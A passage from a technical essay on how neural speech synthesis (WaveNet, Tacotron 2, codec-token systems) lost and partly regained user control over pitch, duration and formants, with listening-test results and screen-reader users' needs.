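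F0 was a weaker control in WaveNet than in a vocoder. A vocoder uses F0 to set the spacing of the pulses, so a request for 200 Hz produces 200 Hz almost by construction. WaveNet adds F0 into each layer's calculation, and the output follows it only because the two agreed in the training recordings, so there is no guarantee that it will follow a pitch the speaker never used. The listening tests measured naturalness, not how closely the output matched the requested F0 curve.

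### A spectrogram in place of F0

Google's Tacotron did without even those inputs. In *Tacotron*, Wang, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues (2017) object that the separate parts of a conventional system take expert labour to design and that their errors compound. Their network learns from pairs of text and audio, takes characters as input and produces a spectrogram. They deliberately gave up low-level settings for high-level ones, expecting some kinds of control to get easier because a single network could take the speaker, the language or even the sentiment as an input from the start.

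In the same year, Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, joined a similar network to a modified WaveNet and called the result Tacotron 2. They wrote that the original WaveNet's inputs, which were linguistic features, durations and F0, "require significant domain expertise to produce". They replaced these with a mel-spectrogram, which a computer can calculate from any recording. Cepstral coefficients had earlier replaced formants for much the same reason.

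Tacotron 2's mel-spectrogram has 80 frequency channels between 125 and 7,600 Hz and a new column every 12.5 milliseconds, so one second of speech is an 80-by-80 grid of 6,400 numbers. In a picture of the grid, a phonetician can find the formants, the silence before a "p", the hiss of an "s" and, at low frequencies, the separate harmonics, whose spacing gives F0. Wang and colleagues compared versions of Tacotron partly by checking how clearly the harmonics and formants showed up in such pictures.

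Editing the picture is much harder than reading it, because every cell combines the source with the filter. On a logarithmic scale the two roughly add:

log(energy in the cell) ≈ log(source energy) + log(filter gain)

The grid stores only the sum of the two parts. Raising the pitch of the vowel in "beet" from 100 to 110 Hz means moving the first harmonic by 10 Hz, the third by 30 Hz and the 23rd by 230 Hz. Each harmonic also needs a new height, because the formants have to stay where they are. The harmonic closest to F2 is the 23rd at 100 Hz but the 21st at 110 Hz. A 200-millisecond vowel covers 1,280 cells, and hundreds of them must change by amounts that depend on an envelope the grid doesn't record. In Merlin, the same edit means multiplying 40 F0 values by 1.1.

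A hand-edited spectrogram might not sound right anyway. Shen, Pang and colleagues trained a vocoder on spectrograms of real recordings, then gave it the slightly smoother ones that their network predicted. Listeners rated the speech lower than when the vocoder was trained and used on the same kind of spectrogram. An awkward manual edit could easily differ more from the training data than those predictions did. A user can't fix the pitch at the vocoder stage either. *Towards End-to-End Prosody Transfer for Expressive Speech Synthesis with Tacotron* (2018) reports that the choice of neural vocoder affected audio fidelity but not prosody.

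### Timing hidden in attention

Merlin and WaveNet both needed a duration for every phoneme. Tacotron works out the timing while generating speech, using attention, a mechanism from machine translation. Before producing each new piece of spectrogram, the network assigns every character of the text a weight, and the weights add up to one. It then mixes its internal codes for the characters in those proportions, and the mixture determines which sound comes next. In a good reading of "speech", the weight stays on the "s" for several columns of the spectrogram, then moves to the "p" and on through the rest of the word. The number of columns spent on the "s" is its length. The network doesn't set that length in advance, so a user has no duration value to change.

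It is possible to read the durations afterwards. Ren, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *FastSpeech*, did this with a related system by counting the columns in which each phoneme had the largest weight:

*d*ᵢ = Σₛ [arg maxₜ *a*ₛ,ₜ = *i*]

Here *d*ᵢ is the duration of phoneme *i*, and *a*ₛ,ₜ is the weight of phoneme *t* in column *s*. Their system calculated several sets of weights in parallel, and not all of them moved through the text in order, so they picked the set that came closest to doing so. They wanted the counts to train a new network with an explicit duration predictor. In the original network, the counts only record what happened, and changing them doesn't affect the speech. *TalkNet 2* (2021) lists as one fault of attention-based systems the lack of an easy way to control word duration or speaking rate.

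Explicit durations had also guaranteed that every phoneme was spoken, in order. A hidden Markov model passes through its states in sequence, whereas attention can move to any part of the text. If it jumps forward, the system skips words, and if it jumps back, the system repeats them. If it doesn't settle on any particular character, the output is gibberish, which Tan and colleagues call attention collapse. *Robust Sequence-to-Sequence Acoustic Modeling with Stepwise Monotonic Attention for Neural TTS* (2019) traces many such errors to attention having to work out durations and pauses implicitly. Tacotron 2 can also stop at the wrong point. At every spectrogram column, it estimates the probability that it has finished, and it stops when this exceeds 0.5. One estimate that is too high can cut a sentence short, and if the estimates stay too low, the system keeps babbling after the sentence should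 have ended.

Published error counts vary widely. Shen, Pang and colleagues checked 100 test sentences and found none with repeated words, one with skipped words and one that failed to end properly. *ProDiff*, a 2022 paper on a faster synthesiser, used 50 sentences chosen for their difficulty. Tacotron 2 made errors in 7 of them when trained on one set of recordings and in 12 when trained on another. FastSpeech 2, which has explicit durations, made errors in 1 and 2 respectively.

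Small tests are a poor way to find rare failures, and Shen, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Attentive Tacotron*, therefore synthesised about 450,000 sentences. They used a speech recogniser to find stretches of more than a second that matched nothing in the text, and calculated what share of the total audio these made up:

| System | Ordinary sentences | Long sentences from the web |
|---|---|---|
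| Tacotron 2, original attention | 16.96% | 46.04% |
| Tacotron 2, best alternative attention | 3.81% | 6.16% |
| Same design with explicit durations | 0.005% | 0.011% |

The researchers let each output run for up to two minutes, so one sentence that never stopped could count for as much as a dozen normal ones, and the 46 per cent is therefore not the share of sentences that failed. But the same limit applied to every system, and explicit durations reduced the unmatched audio by a factor of several hundred even compared with the better form of attention.

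Prosody was a more common problem. Shen, Pang and colleagues judged that 23 of the 100 sentences they checked had unnatural pitch or emphasis on the wrong syllable or word. A WaveNet user could have corrected the F0 curve and run the program again, whereas a Tacotron 2 user could change the wording or punctuation without knowing whether it would help.

### Why the same sentence comes out differently

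Statistical parametric systems were repeatable, but WaveNet draws each sample at random. Tacotron 2 adds randomness earlier through dropout, which randomly switches off units in the network. Engineers normally use dropout only in training, to stop a network from relying too much on any one unit. Tacotron 2 also keeps it on when generating speech, in the small layers that process the previous column of the spectrogram, where about half the units are off at any moment.

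Shen, Pang and colleagues say they left dropout on during synthesis to vary the output. Wang and colleagues had already found this noise critical in the first Tacotron, because it helped the network handle text that can plausibly be read aloud in several ways. A system that always produced the average of those readings would bring back the over-smoothing of hidden Markov models. Random choice lets the system produce a single reading instead, so the randomness that makes neural speech unpredictable also gives it some of its liveliness.

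Klatt's program also used random numbers, but only to make noise, and the user's settings still determined the pitch and timing. In WaveNet and Tacotron, each step's output becomes part of the next step's input, so a different random draw near the start of a sentence can alter the pitch and pace of everything after it.

Fixing the random numbers makes the output repeatable for an identical request. It helps less when a phonetician wants to replace one consonant and keep the rest of the sentence unchanged, because the new consonant also changes the input to every later step. In such systems, it is hard to tell whether an unwanted change elsewhere in the sentence came from random sampling or from the edit.

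### Speech as a sequence of tokens

VALL-E and more recent systems such as CosyVoice and Qwen3-TTS use a language model to predict speech tokens, much as a chatbot predicts pieces of words. In VALL-E, the tokens come from a neural audio codec, a network trained to compress sound and rebuild it. The codec's encoder turns recordings into tokens. To synthesise speech, the language model supplies the tokens, and the codec's decoder turns them into a waveform.

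A codec has to reproduce everything audible in a recording, so its tokens contain timbre, prosody, linguistic content and even phase (the alignment of the sound's component waves) all at once (Zhu, Lv and colleagues, 2023, *Vec-Tok Speech*). A user of VALL-E influences these by supplying a few seconds of recorded speech, and the model continues in the same manner. Zhu and colleagues complain that the recording determines too much, because a user can't combine the timbre of one recording with the speaking style of another. Their system separates the two by using a different kind of token for the language model.

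Skipped and repeated words persisted in these systems. *NaturalSpeech 2* (2023) reports a high error rate for VALL-E on a standard set of 50 difficult sentences. *Robust and Unbounded Length Generalization in Autoregressive Transformer-Based Text-to-Speech* (2024) tested a language-model-style synthesiser on 27 phrases that repeat a word many times. The synthesiser made mistakes in 14 of them, and the mistakes tended to get worse as the repetitions increased. A version whose attention tracked its position in the text made none, so the fault can be fixed without returning to explicit durations.

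Most of these codecs produce their tokens by *residual vector quantisation*. The encoder converts each short stretch of sound into a vector, a list of numbers. The codec also has several codebooks, each a numbered list of vectors learned in training. It finds the entry in the first codebook nearest to the encoder's vector, records that entry's number as a token and subtracts the entry from the vector, leaving a residual. It then repeats these steps on the residual with the second codebook, and so on through the rest.

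Single numbers can stand in for the vectors. To encode 7.36 with three small codebooks, the steps are:

| Codebook entries | Value to encode | Nearest entry | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 8, 12 | 7.36 | 8 | −0.64 |
| −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −0.64 | −0.5 | −0.14 |
| −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | −0.14 | −0.1 | −0.04 |

The decoder starts from the sum of the chosen entries, 7.4, which is close to the original. With only the first token, it would start from 8. SpeechTokenizer is a codec with eight codebooks and 50 vectors per second, so it produces 400 tokens for each second of speech.

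A token from a later codebook corrects the error left by the earlier ones. It need not correspond to breathiness or tongue height, or have the same audible effect in every context. Researchers often describe the codebooks as running from coarse properties to fine ones, and if that were right, a person would at least know where to look for a given property.

### Can anyone read the tokens?

In *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025) looked for content, speaker identity and pitch in the tokens. They represented content with 100 categories from HuBERT, a network trained on unlabelled speech. These categories roughly follow speech sounds. If each codec token always occurred with the same category, someone could compile a dictionary that lists the category for each token.

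BigCodec, which has a single large codebook, has no such dictionary. On average, a token's most frequent category accounted for only 8 per cent of its occurrences. Tokens from SpeechTokenizer's first codebook matched the categories far more closely, but its designers had trained that codebook to imitate HuBERT, so the match is partly circular. They intended the later codebooks to handle voice and prosody, but Sadok and colleagues found linguistic content in those too, as they did in the later codebooks of Mimi, a codec designed to prevent this.

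In a plot of 720 utterances by 24 people, the utterances hardly grouped by speaker in SpeechTokenizer's first codebook. They formed clear groups in the fourth and looser ones in the eighth.

Pitch was the hardest to find. The researchers plotted the tokens that occurred with one particular vowel, coloured by average pitch. They saw no pattern apart from a small cluster of high-pitched tokens in SpeechTokenizer's second codebook, and the pitch of a typical token varied by around 40 Hz between occurrences. The plots reduce many dimensions to two, which could hide some structure, but a separate statistical measure that doesn't depend on them also found much less information about pitch than about content or identity.

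Yet a network that Sadok and colleagues trained on whole sequences of tokens could estimate pitch well, although its average error was about 40 per cent larger with SpeechTokenizer, and about 50 per cent larger with BigCodec, than with a mel-spectrogram. The pitch must therefore be in the tokens, spread over combinations of them and their neighbours. A phonetician can measure F0 on a spectrogram with a ruler, but needs a second network, as obscure as the first, to get it from tokens.

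Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, tested the coarse-to-fine idea on 17 codecs. They rebuilt each recording from the first codebook alone, then from the first two, and so on up to the full stack of between 4 and 32. Automatic classifiers judged seven traits in every version: sex, age, accent, voice quality, emotion, speech flow (fluent or stammering, for instance) and non-verbal sounds such as laughter. The researchers then compared each judgement with the classifier's judgement of the original recording, using Cohen's kappa:

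κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

*p*ₒ is how often the two judgements agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A trait's *depth* is the point in the stack where κ first reaches 90 per cent of its value with all the codebooks. Depth runs from 0 for the first codebook to 1 for the last, so a trait that reaches this threshold at the third of eight codebooks has a depth of 2/7, or 0.29.

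Sex needed the fewest codebooks on average, followed by speech flow. Voice quality and age needed the most, with emotion, accent and non-verbal sounds in between. The number also varied within each trait. Laughter needed about 20 per cent of the codebooks, while coughs and sneezes needed 50 to 60 per cent. Deep and shrill voices appeared in early codebooks, but a staccato rhythm appeared later than a singsong one. Irish and South African accents needed more codebooks than the most common varieties of English, possibly because the codecs' training data contained fewer examples of them. It is hard to call this order "coarse to fine", because a sneeze isn't obviously a finer detail than a laugh, and a speaker's age is no finer a detail than their sex.

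Lee and colleagues used no human listeners, and a classifier may recognise a speaker's sex from pitch alone in a reconstruction that sounds quite different to a person. Their recordings were mostly English, and the emotion test had only ten speakers. Depth is relative to each codec's best result, so a codec that preserves a trait badly can still have a shallow depth for it.

The larger problem for control is that depth measures how many codebooks a trait needs, but doesn't identify a codebook that holds it. Voice quality may become recognisable at the sixth codebook because of what the first five already contain. Altering only the sixth might not change the voice quality, and might also change the accent.

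### What users could still set

Phoneme input was the most useful control that survived. Tacotron and Tacotron 2 took ordinary characters, and 6 of the 100 sentences that Shen, Pang and colleagues checked contained mispronunciations. Listeners also noticed trouble with names. With character input, a user can correct a word only by misspelling it until it sounds right. Many later systems, including FastSpeech and the language model in *Vec-Tok Speech*, went back to phonemes, so a user can correct a name exactly. Even the first Tacotron relied on a conventional step to turn "16" into "sixteen".

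Choosing a speaker became easier. A single WaveNet could imitate any of 109 people given the right label, though it also picked up the acoustics of their recordings. The token systems can imitate a new speaker from a few seconds of speech. Klatt's users would have needed weeks of measurement to do the same, if they could have done it at all.

Control over formants suffered most. In their survey of controllable synthesis, Xie and colleagues classify recent systems by whether they offer control of pitch, energy, speed, prosody, timbre, emotion or acoustic surroundings, or accept a description in words, but they have no category for formants.

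The table below compares the basic form of each design, before researchers added pitch and duration predictors to some of them. "Direct" means that users can set the quantity, or the parts that make it up, to chosen values. "Indirect" means that they can influence it by changing something else, such as the punctuation or a sample recording. Users of Klatt's synthesizer could set every item directly, though this was laborious. WaveNet with an F0 input resembles the first column, except that it gives users no control over formants or voice quality.

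| Control | Vocoder parameters (Merlin) | Attention and mel-spectrogram (Tacotron 2) | Codec tokens (VALL-E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | Direct | Absent | Indirect, through a recording |
| Formants | Indirect, by reshaping the envelope | Absent | Absent |
| Duration | Direct | Absent | Indirect, through a recording |
| Emphasis | Direct, through F0 and duration | Indirect, through wording and punctuation | Indirect, through wording and punctuation |
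| Voice quality | Partly direct, through noise in each band | Absent | Indirect, through a recording |
| Speaker | Direct, if trained on several voices | Direct, if trained on several voices | Indirect, but for almost any voice |
| Pronunciation | Direct | Direct with phoneme input, otherwise indirect | Direct with phoneme input, otherwise indirect |

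## How much did quality improve, and who missed the lost controls?

Google's researchers measured the gain in naturalness for WaveNet in 2016 and for Tacotron 2 in 2017. Both times they collected mean opinion scores and compared the new network with concatenative and statistical parametric systems built from the same recordings. Van den Oord and colleagues tested WaveNet in two languages, and Shen and colleagues tested Tacotron 2 in English:

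| Speech | WaveNet test, English | WaveNet test, Mandarin | Tacotron 2 test, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parametric | 3.67 | 3.79 | 3.49 |
| Concatenative | 3.86 | 3.47 | 4.17 |
| WaveNet, with F0 and durations as inputs | 4.21 | 4.08 | 4.34 |
| Tacotron 2 | not tested | not tested | 4.53 |
| Human recordings | 4.55 | 4.21 | 4.58 |

Each column is a separate test, so scores can only be compared within a column. WaveNet closed about half the gap between the best older system and a human voice in English, and more than two thirds of it in Mandarin.

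Tacotron 2 scored almost as high as the recordings, but its test sentences shared common words and recurring patterns with its training data, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the score. When raters compared the synthetic and human versions of each sentence side by side, they slightly preferred the human one, by 0.27 on a scale from −3 to 3. In their comments, they mostly cited occasional mispronunciations. On 37 news headlines, which were less like the training data, Tacotron 2 scored 4.15 and WaveNet 4.14.

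In the 2017 test, WaveNet scored 0.85 points above the parametric system, and Tacotron 2, which did not use the F0 and duration inputs, added another 0.19. Most of the measured gain came while users could still set pitch and timing. But much of the improvement came from replacing the conventional vocoder, which also removed settings such as the noise in each frequency band. When Shen and colleagues paired a version of their spectrogram network with Griffin-Lim, an older algorithm that estimates a waveform from a spectrogram, it scored 3.94. The same design scored 4.51 with WaveNet as the vocoder.

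### How natural is synthetic speech in 2026?

Synthetic speech can now deceive people. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), Simon King, who has led the Blizzard Challenge since 2007, calls this a step change after decades of gradual improvement. He also says that current systems are less predictable and less stable than older ones, and that researchers don't yet fully understand their behaviour.

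*The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) argues for directly measuring how often listeners mistake synthetic speech for human speech, a measure it calls the "human fooling rate". Systems that had supposedly matched humans in comparative ratings often failed this test. Commercial systems came close to passing, while open-source ones still did poorly in natural conversation.

Qwen3-TTS did better than its open rivals in a small test in October 2026. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) played listeners a clip from a real meeting and a cloned voice speaking the same words, and asked which was real. If listeners couldn't tell the two apart, they would choose the clone half the time. They chose Qwen3-TTS in 36 per cent of rounds when it received only a numerical summary of the speaker's voice, and in 27 per cent when it received a recording and transcript.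 No other system exceeded 9 per cent. The test had only three listeners, too few to establish which of the two methods was better.

The listeners relied partly on background noise and breathing, which the clones lacked, though this is arguably as much a fault of the test as of the voices. But they also noticed that the clones kept a steady pace where real speakers sped up and slowed down, and two listeners found the clones emotionally flat in acted dialogue.

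Baroudi and colleagues also changed one word in the transcript that accompanied the sample recording. This shouldn't affect the new sentence, yet the share of clips flagged for repeated, skipped or invented words rose from 1.1 to 14.4 per cent. With three-word transcripts, the share reached 65 per cent. The flags are based on duration and overcount errors, but the rise is still large. In 7 per cent of all clips, the replacement word was audible in the new speech.

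### Which changes brought the improvement?

A system like Tacotron differs from Merlin in so many ways that a comparison of the two can't show which difference helped. Watts, Henter and colleagues, in *Where do the improvements come from in sequence-to-sequence neural TTS?* (2019), therefore built a series of intermediate systems between Merlin and DCTTS, an end-to-end system similar to Tacotron. They changed three main things:

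- *Text analysis.* Merlin uses features that experts designed, such as a word's part of speech. DCTTS learns its own from the phonemes and punctuation.
- *Timing.* Merlin uses explicit durations, and DCTTS uses attention.
- *Acoustic feedback.* DCTTS receives its own earlier output as an input, whereas Merlin receives only the position within each phoneme.

Twenty-four listeners rated 11 systems on the same sentences, giving 480 sets of ratings. The researchers rescaled each set so that its lowest rating became 0 and its highest 100. The average effects were:

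| Change | Effect on rating |
|---|---|
| Adding acoustic feedback | +52.3 |
| Learning the text analysis, with explicit timing | +13.2 |
| Learning the text analysis, with attention | +34.4 |
| Switching to attention, with expert text features | −17.9 |
| Switching to attention, with learned text analysis | +3.2, not significant |

Attention removed the duration setting and did not reliably make speech sound more natural. With the expert features, it made the speech worse by skipping and jumbling segments. Its advantage was that engineers could train timing and sound together instead of in separate steps, so users lost a control largely for the convenience of the people building the voice.

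Acoustic feedback had by far the largest effect, but part of that gain only made up for an earlier loss. Watts and colleagues had first simplified Merlin to make the systems comparable, which alone lowered its score by 47.6 points. The version with feedback and expert text features still scored significantly higher than the original Merlin.

Feedback added only 1.9 points when the system predicted vocoder parameters instead of a spectrogram. The researchers had expected a difference of this kind. In a spectrogram, the harmonics must line up from one column to the next, and a network that predicts each column separately blurs them, which made the voice hoarse. A vocoder receives F0 as a number and generates the harmonics from it. Feedback may therefore have helped partly by compensating for the loss of explicit F0. I would not rely on the exact figures, because the systems with vocoder parameters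 sounded so poor that Watts and colleagues advise caution in comparing them.

### Easy listening without a neural vocoder

Naturalness ratings don't measure how much effort a listener needs to understand speech. In *Modern Speech Synthesis for Phonetic Sciences*, Malisz and colleagues measured both naturalness and listening effort, using natural recordings and five kinds of synthetic speech. Two of the synthetic kinds were copies of recordings, one passed through a conventional vocoder called MagPhase and the other rebuilt from a mel-spectrogram with Griffin-Lim. The other three were generated from text: Merlin with MagPhase, DCTTS with Griffin-Lim, and OVE III, a rule-based formant synthesiser.

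In the first test, 20 native English speakers rated the naturalness of all six versions of each sentence in a setup close to MUSHRA, giving 799 ratings per system. They rated the formant synthesiser below each of the others at least 99 per cent of the time. Merlin did much better but still sounded clearly less natural than a person. Leaving out ties, listeners rated Merlin above the natural recording in 0.38 per cent of comparisons, and the vocoder copy above it in 5.7 per cent.

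The second test used 20 listeners and 100 words from pairs that differ in a single sound. Each word came at a fixed place in a carrier sentence, and listeners pressed one of two buttons as soon as they knew which word they had heard. Each listener heard every word from all six sources and gave 600 responses.

| Speech | Difference in log response time from natural | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | reference | 2.6% |
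| Copy through MagPhase | 0.02 | 2.5% |
| Merlin | 0.02 | 3.0% |
| Copy through Griffin-Lim | −0.001 | 4.0% |
| DCTTS | 0.04, significant | 5.8% |
| OVE III (formant) | 0.09, significant | 6.0% |

If these are natural logarithms, listeners took about 9 per cent longer with the formant synthesiser and 4 per cent longer with DCTTS. The delay with DCTTS more likely came from the spectrogram that the network predicted than from Griffin-Lim, because the copy that used Griffin-Lim caused no delay. DCTTS was trained on only about 2,000 sentences from the target speaker, plus 11,600 from someone else, so a better-trained end-to-end system might have done as well as Merlin.

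Merlin's result matters most for the question of control because Merlin kept explicit F0 and durations, and listeners still recognised its words about as quickly and accurately as natural ones. The test was too small to rule out a slight delay, but Merlin avoided the large processing difficulty of formant synthesis without giving up the pitch setting. Malisz and colleagues left neural vocoders for later work because of the computing power required. They also left control for later, so the experiment doesn't show whether Merlin's speech would have stayed easy to process after a phonetician had changed its pitch or timing.

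### Why phoneticians kept their old tools

Speech scientists and engineers worked closely together in the days of formant synthesis. Malisz and colleagues argue, in *The speech synthesis phoneticians need is both realistic and controllable*, that the two groups drifted apart because they came to pursue "orthogonal goals". Engineers wanted realism, and from concatenative synthesis onwards they got more of it by modelling less explicitly and using more data. This meant discarding the explicit parameters that phoneticians needed for control. Engineers mostly built systems for commercial products, and few customers needed controls as fine as moving a second formant by 100 Hz.

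Phoneticians continued to make their test sounds with formant synthesis, MBROLA and methods such as PSOLA, which changes the pitch and duration of a recording by rearranging short pieces of its waveform. They also tended to start from recorded speech instead of text, perhaps because a recording already contains the detail that a text-to-speech system has to generate. Malisz and colleagues give this account of their own field, but they did not survey how many laboratories used each tool.

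"Orthogonal" fits because the goals were independent, not opposed. The Merlin result and the failure of attention to improve naturalness both suggest that engineers could have kept pitch and duration settings with little loss of quality. The case for keeping expert text features is weaker, because Watts and colleagues found that learning did better. None of these experiments tested a system that combined formant settings with modern quality, so the effect on quality of keeping those settings was unknown. Malisz and colleagues expected that publicly funded universities would have to do that work.

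### What blind listeners wanted before WaveNet

Blind people use synthetic speech far more than most people do. *Text-To-Speech for individuals with vision loss* (Podsiadło and Chahar, 2016) reports that 33 per cent of the requests to Google's on-device synthesiser came from TalkBack, the Android screen reader. Google ran 14 focus groups and individual listening tests with 90 daily users of synthetic speech in England, the United States and Spain. Seventy-one per cent of them had no sight.

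Intelligibility mattered most to participants, including at high speed, followed by delay. When Podsiadło and Chahar asked how much delay was acceptable, participants said they would notice any at all. Someone who relies on speech while typing hears it after every few keystrokes, so even short delays add up. Participants welcomed naturalness as long as it didn't reduce clarity or speed. For navigation and work, experienced users were content with a robotic voice, and preferred a consistently robotic one to a human-sounding one that sometimes went wrong. Newcomers preferred natural voices at closer to normal speed. Everyone would still choose a recorded audiobook over a synthesiser.

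Participants also rated 95 candidate voices, most of them recordings of professional voice artists rather than synthetic speech. The ratings therefore show what sort of speaker people wanted to hear, usually someone mature, calm and not very expressive.

The study took place in 2014 and 2015, so its participants' complaints were not about neural synthesis. Podsiadło and Chahar list no requests for breathiness or vocal-tract size settings. The requests they do list are good evidence that these users needed speed and consistency, but only indirect evidence that they needed a large panel of controls.

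### Two neural voices in a screen reader

Samuel Proulx gives more direct evidence in *The State of Modern AI Text To Speech Systems* (2026). He uses a screen reader and writes add-ons for NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows. He reports that blind users often listen at 800 to 900 words per minute, about four times the speed of conversation. He also reports that most English-speaking blind users in the West prefer Eloquence, a formant synthesiser last updated in 2003. He connected two small neural systems, Supertonic and Kitten TTS, to NVDA and judged both unsuitable.

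Some of his objections are not about control. Kitten TTS needed about 103 additional software packages and Supertonic just over 30, which slowed NVDA down and exposed it to any security flaw in them. Both systems also needed a whole chunk of text before they could start speaking, which is a problem for screen-reader users, who constantly interrupt and jump ahead.

Engineers can make a neural system smaller and faster without restoring any of the lost controls. *Compact Neural TTS Voices for Accessibility* (Jain, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple system that takes up 18 megabytes and responds in 13 milliseconds on a recent iOS device, compared with 73 megabytes and 27 milliseconds for the larger system it was based on. The small system scored 4.09 for naturalness, against 4.19 for the large one and 4.51 for human recordings. The researchers didn't test very fast speech or whether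 users could change the voice.

One participant in a Hacker News discussion of Proulx's article thought he had set the models up badly. The commenter pointed out that a developer can make the first chunk very short, and that Supertonic had then begun speaking within about 0.05 seconds. Others asked whether anyone could understand it at 1,000 words per minute. The commenter replied with how fast it generated audio, which does not show whether listeners could understand it. Another person, who listens to text without a screen reader, had also heard neural voices skip words and produce garbled sounds.

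Proulx's second complaint about both systems was that they skipped words, misread numbers and clipped short phrases. His last was about missing settings. Older synthesisers let users adjust pitch, speed, volume, breathiness, roughness and head size, which makes the speaker sound physically larger or smaller. Screen readers also change the voice while reading, such as by raising the pitch for a capital letter, so when the pitch is fixed, users lose that information as well as the ability to choose a pitch.

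Both neural systems had a speed setting, but Proulx found that its effect varied between voices and even between utterances. In *Supertonic TTS for NVDA*, the notes to his add-on, he writes that raising the speed made Supertonic skip words instead of speaking faster. That fails the independence test badly, because changing the speed also changes which words are spoken. He recommends Supertonic only for reading long passages aloud, and notes that its pitch can't be changed.

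This is one expert's trial of two small systems, without measurements, and his preferences are those of someone who listens to very fast speech. NV Access' *In-Process 10th April 2026* (2026) describes NVDA's default synthesizer, Windows OneCore, as fairly human-sounding. NVDA also includes eSpeak NG, which is more responsive. The choice of default suggests that not every blind user wants a robotic voice, though it doesn't show what people prefer.

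Newer products suggest that which settings are missing depends on the system. In August 2026, Kushnir offered neural voices for Apple's screen reader, VoiceOver, with separate speed, pitch and volume settings for each voice (*Announcing the first public beta of Runa TTS for iOS*). One tester called the voices very responsive. Another heard no rise in pitch on capital letters with any voice, though a third suggested checking VoiceOver's own settings first.

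Other developers have gone back to formants. TGSpeechBox, an open-source formant synthesiser, reached iOS in April 2026. AppleVis' *TGSpeechBox* (2026) lists settings for inflection, tremor and breathiness, and an editor for individual speech sounds. In *TGSpeechBox v-299*, the developer, tgeczy, argues that choosing the voice a blind person listens to all day is deeply personal, and that phones offer hardly any choice. One slider, named "formant sharpness" in the *NV Speech Player v2.7 Release Notes*, makes speech crisper or more muffled by narrowing or widening the resonances, which Klatt's users did by typing in bandwidths.

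## Can the old parameters be built into a neural synthesiser?

Engineers can restore a lost setting by measuring what it controlled in every training recording and giving the measurements to the network as an extra input. The network learns how speech sounds when the value is high or low, and a user can later set the value. This is supervised control, because a person decides in advance what each input stands for. It has worked well for pitch, loudness and duration. Formants have been harder to control, because software often mismeasures them and they rarely vary one at a time in natural speech.

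### Pitch, loudness and duration

The network in *FastSpeech 2* takes phoneme duration, pitch (F0) and energy (roughly, loudness) as inputs. Before training, an alignment program marks where each phoneme starts and ends, and other software measures pitch and energy for each column of the spectrogram. The network trains on these measured values, while three small predictors learn to estimate them from the text. During synthesis there is no recording to measure, so the predictors supply the values, and a user can override them. FastPitch, a similar system from the same year, uses one average pitch value per phoneme, which is easier to predict than a detailed curve, according to *VarianceFlow* (2023).

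FastSpeech 2 rounds each F0 value to one of 256 steps. Each step has its own learned vector, which the model adds to its hidden representation for that moment. A pitch that the speaker never used has no trained vector, so FastSpeech 2, like WaveNet, handles unfamiliar pitches poorly.

The extra inputs did not make the speech worse. Listeners gave FastSpeech 2 a mean opinion score of 3.83, compared with 3.70 for Tacotron 2 with the same vocoder. Text does not fully determine pitch and energy, so a network that receives them has less to infer.

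*Controllable neural text-to-speech synthesis using intuitive prosodic features* (Raitio, Rasipuram and Castellani, 2020), a paper from Apple, adds five sliders to a system like Tacotron 2. The sliders set a sentence's average pitch, pitch range, phoneme duration, energy and spectral tilt (how quickly energy falls off towards high frequencies). Each runs from −1 to 1, which for average pitch means from 144 to 324 Hz. The researchers synthesised 199 sentences at nine positions of each slider and measured only the quantity that slider was meant to change. Pitch followed its slider almost perfectly, and the other quantities followed theirs well. They did not test whether moving one slider also changed the quantities controlled by the others.

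Quality fell at some of the extremes. With pitch at its maximum, for example, the voice stayed at the top of the speaker's range for the whole sentence. The new system was also slightly worse than the original when nobody touched the sliders. Listeners who rated single sentences scored the new system at 4.23 and the original at 4.26, which is no real difference, but in side-by-side comparisons they preferred the original 48 per cent of the time and the new one 26 per cent.

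Raitio and colleagues also gave the sliders to people who write dialogue for a voice assistant and asked them to improve ten badly delivered lines. Eight listeners chose the adjusted versions 63 per cent of the time. The test was tiny, but users of Tacotron 2 could not make this sort of correction. The sliders still apply to a whole sentence, so a writer can't use them to stress one word.

### An oscillator that follows F0

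*Neural source-filter waveform models for statistical parametric speech synthesis* (Wang, Takaki and Yamagishi, 2019) describes neural vocoders that use F0 more directly than WaveNet does. An oscillator generates a tone at the requested frequency, and a network shapes that tone into speech. At 16,000 samples per second, the oscillator produces a 200 Hz tone by repeating every 80 samples, whether or not the speaker ever used that pitch. The network can still spoil the result, but it starts from a signal with the right pitch.

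This restored much of the control over the source. Pérez Zarazaga, Malisz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Speaker-independent neural formant synthesis* that such vocoders are a better starting point for changing pitch but don't necessarily help with formants.

### Formants as inputs

Some of the researchers who had complained that modern synthesis was useless to phoneticians tried to fix this with *Wavebender GAN* (Döhler Beck, Wennberg and colleagues, 2022), which starts from a recording instead of text. Software measures F0, F1, F2, the spectral slope and the spectral centroid (the average frequency of the sound, weighted by energy), and marks which parts are voiced. One network turns these measurements into a mel-spectrogram, a second sharpens it, and the neural vocoder HiFi-GAN produces the waveform. A phonetician can change the speech by editing the measurements before the first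 network runs.

Five numbers and a voicing flag are nearly enough to reproduce one person's speech. Listeners rated unedited copies made from these values 4.12 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for copies that HiFi-GAN made from the original spectrograms.

Editing was less successful. At first, when the requested pitch differed from the recorded one, the speech got worse and didn't match the requested pitch accurately. Döhler Beck and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few high and low pitches, so they added pitch-shifted copies of the recordings, which helped. They didn't add copies with shifted formants, which they think is why F1 and F2 remained harder to control.

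Wavebender GAN needed about 24 hours of speech from one person. Pérez Zarazaga and colleagues trained a simpler network on recordings of 110 English speakers, some of whom they held back for testing, and added F3, F4 and energy to the inputs. The network could copy voices that were not in its training data.

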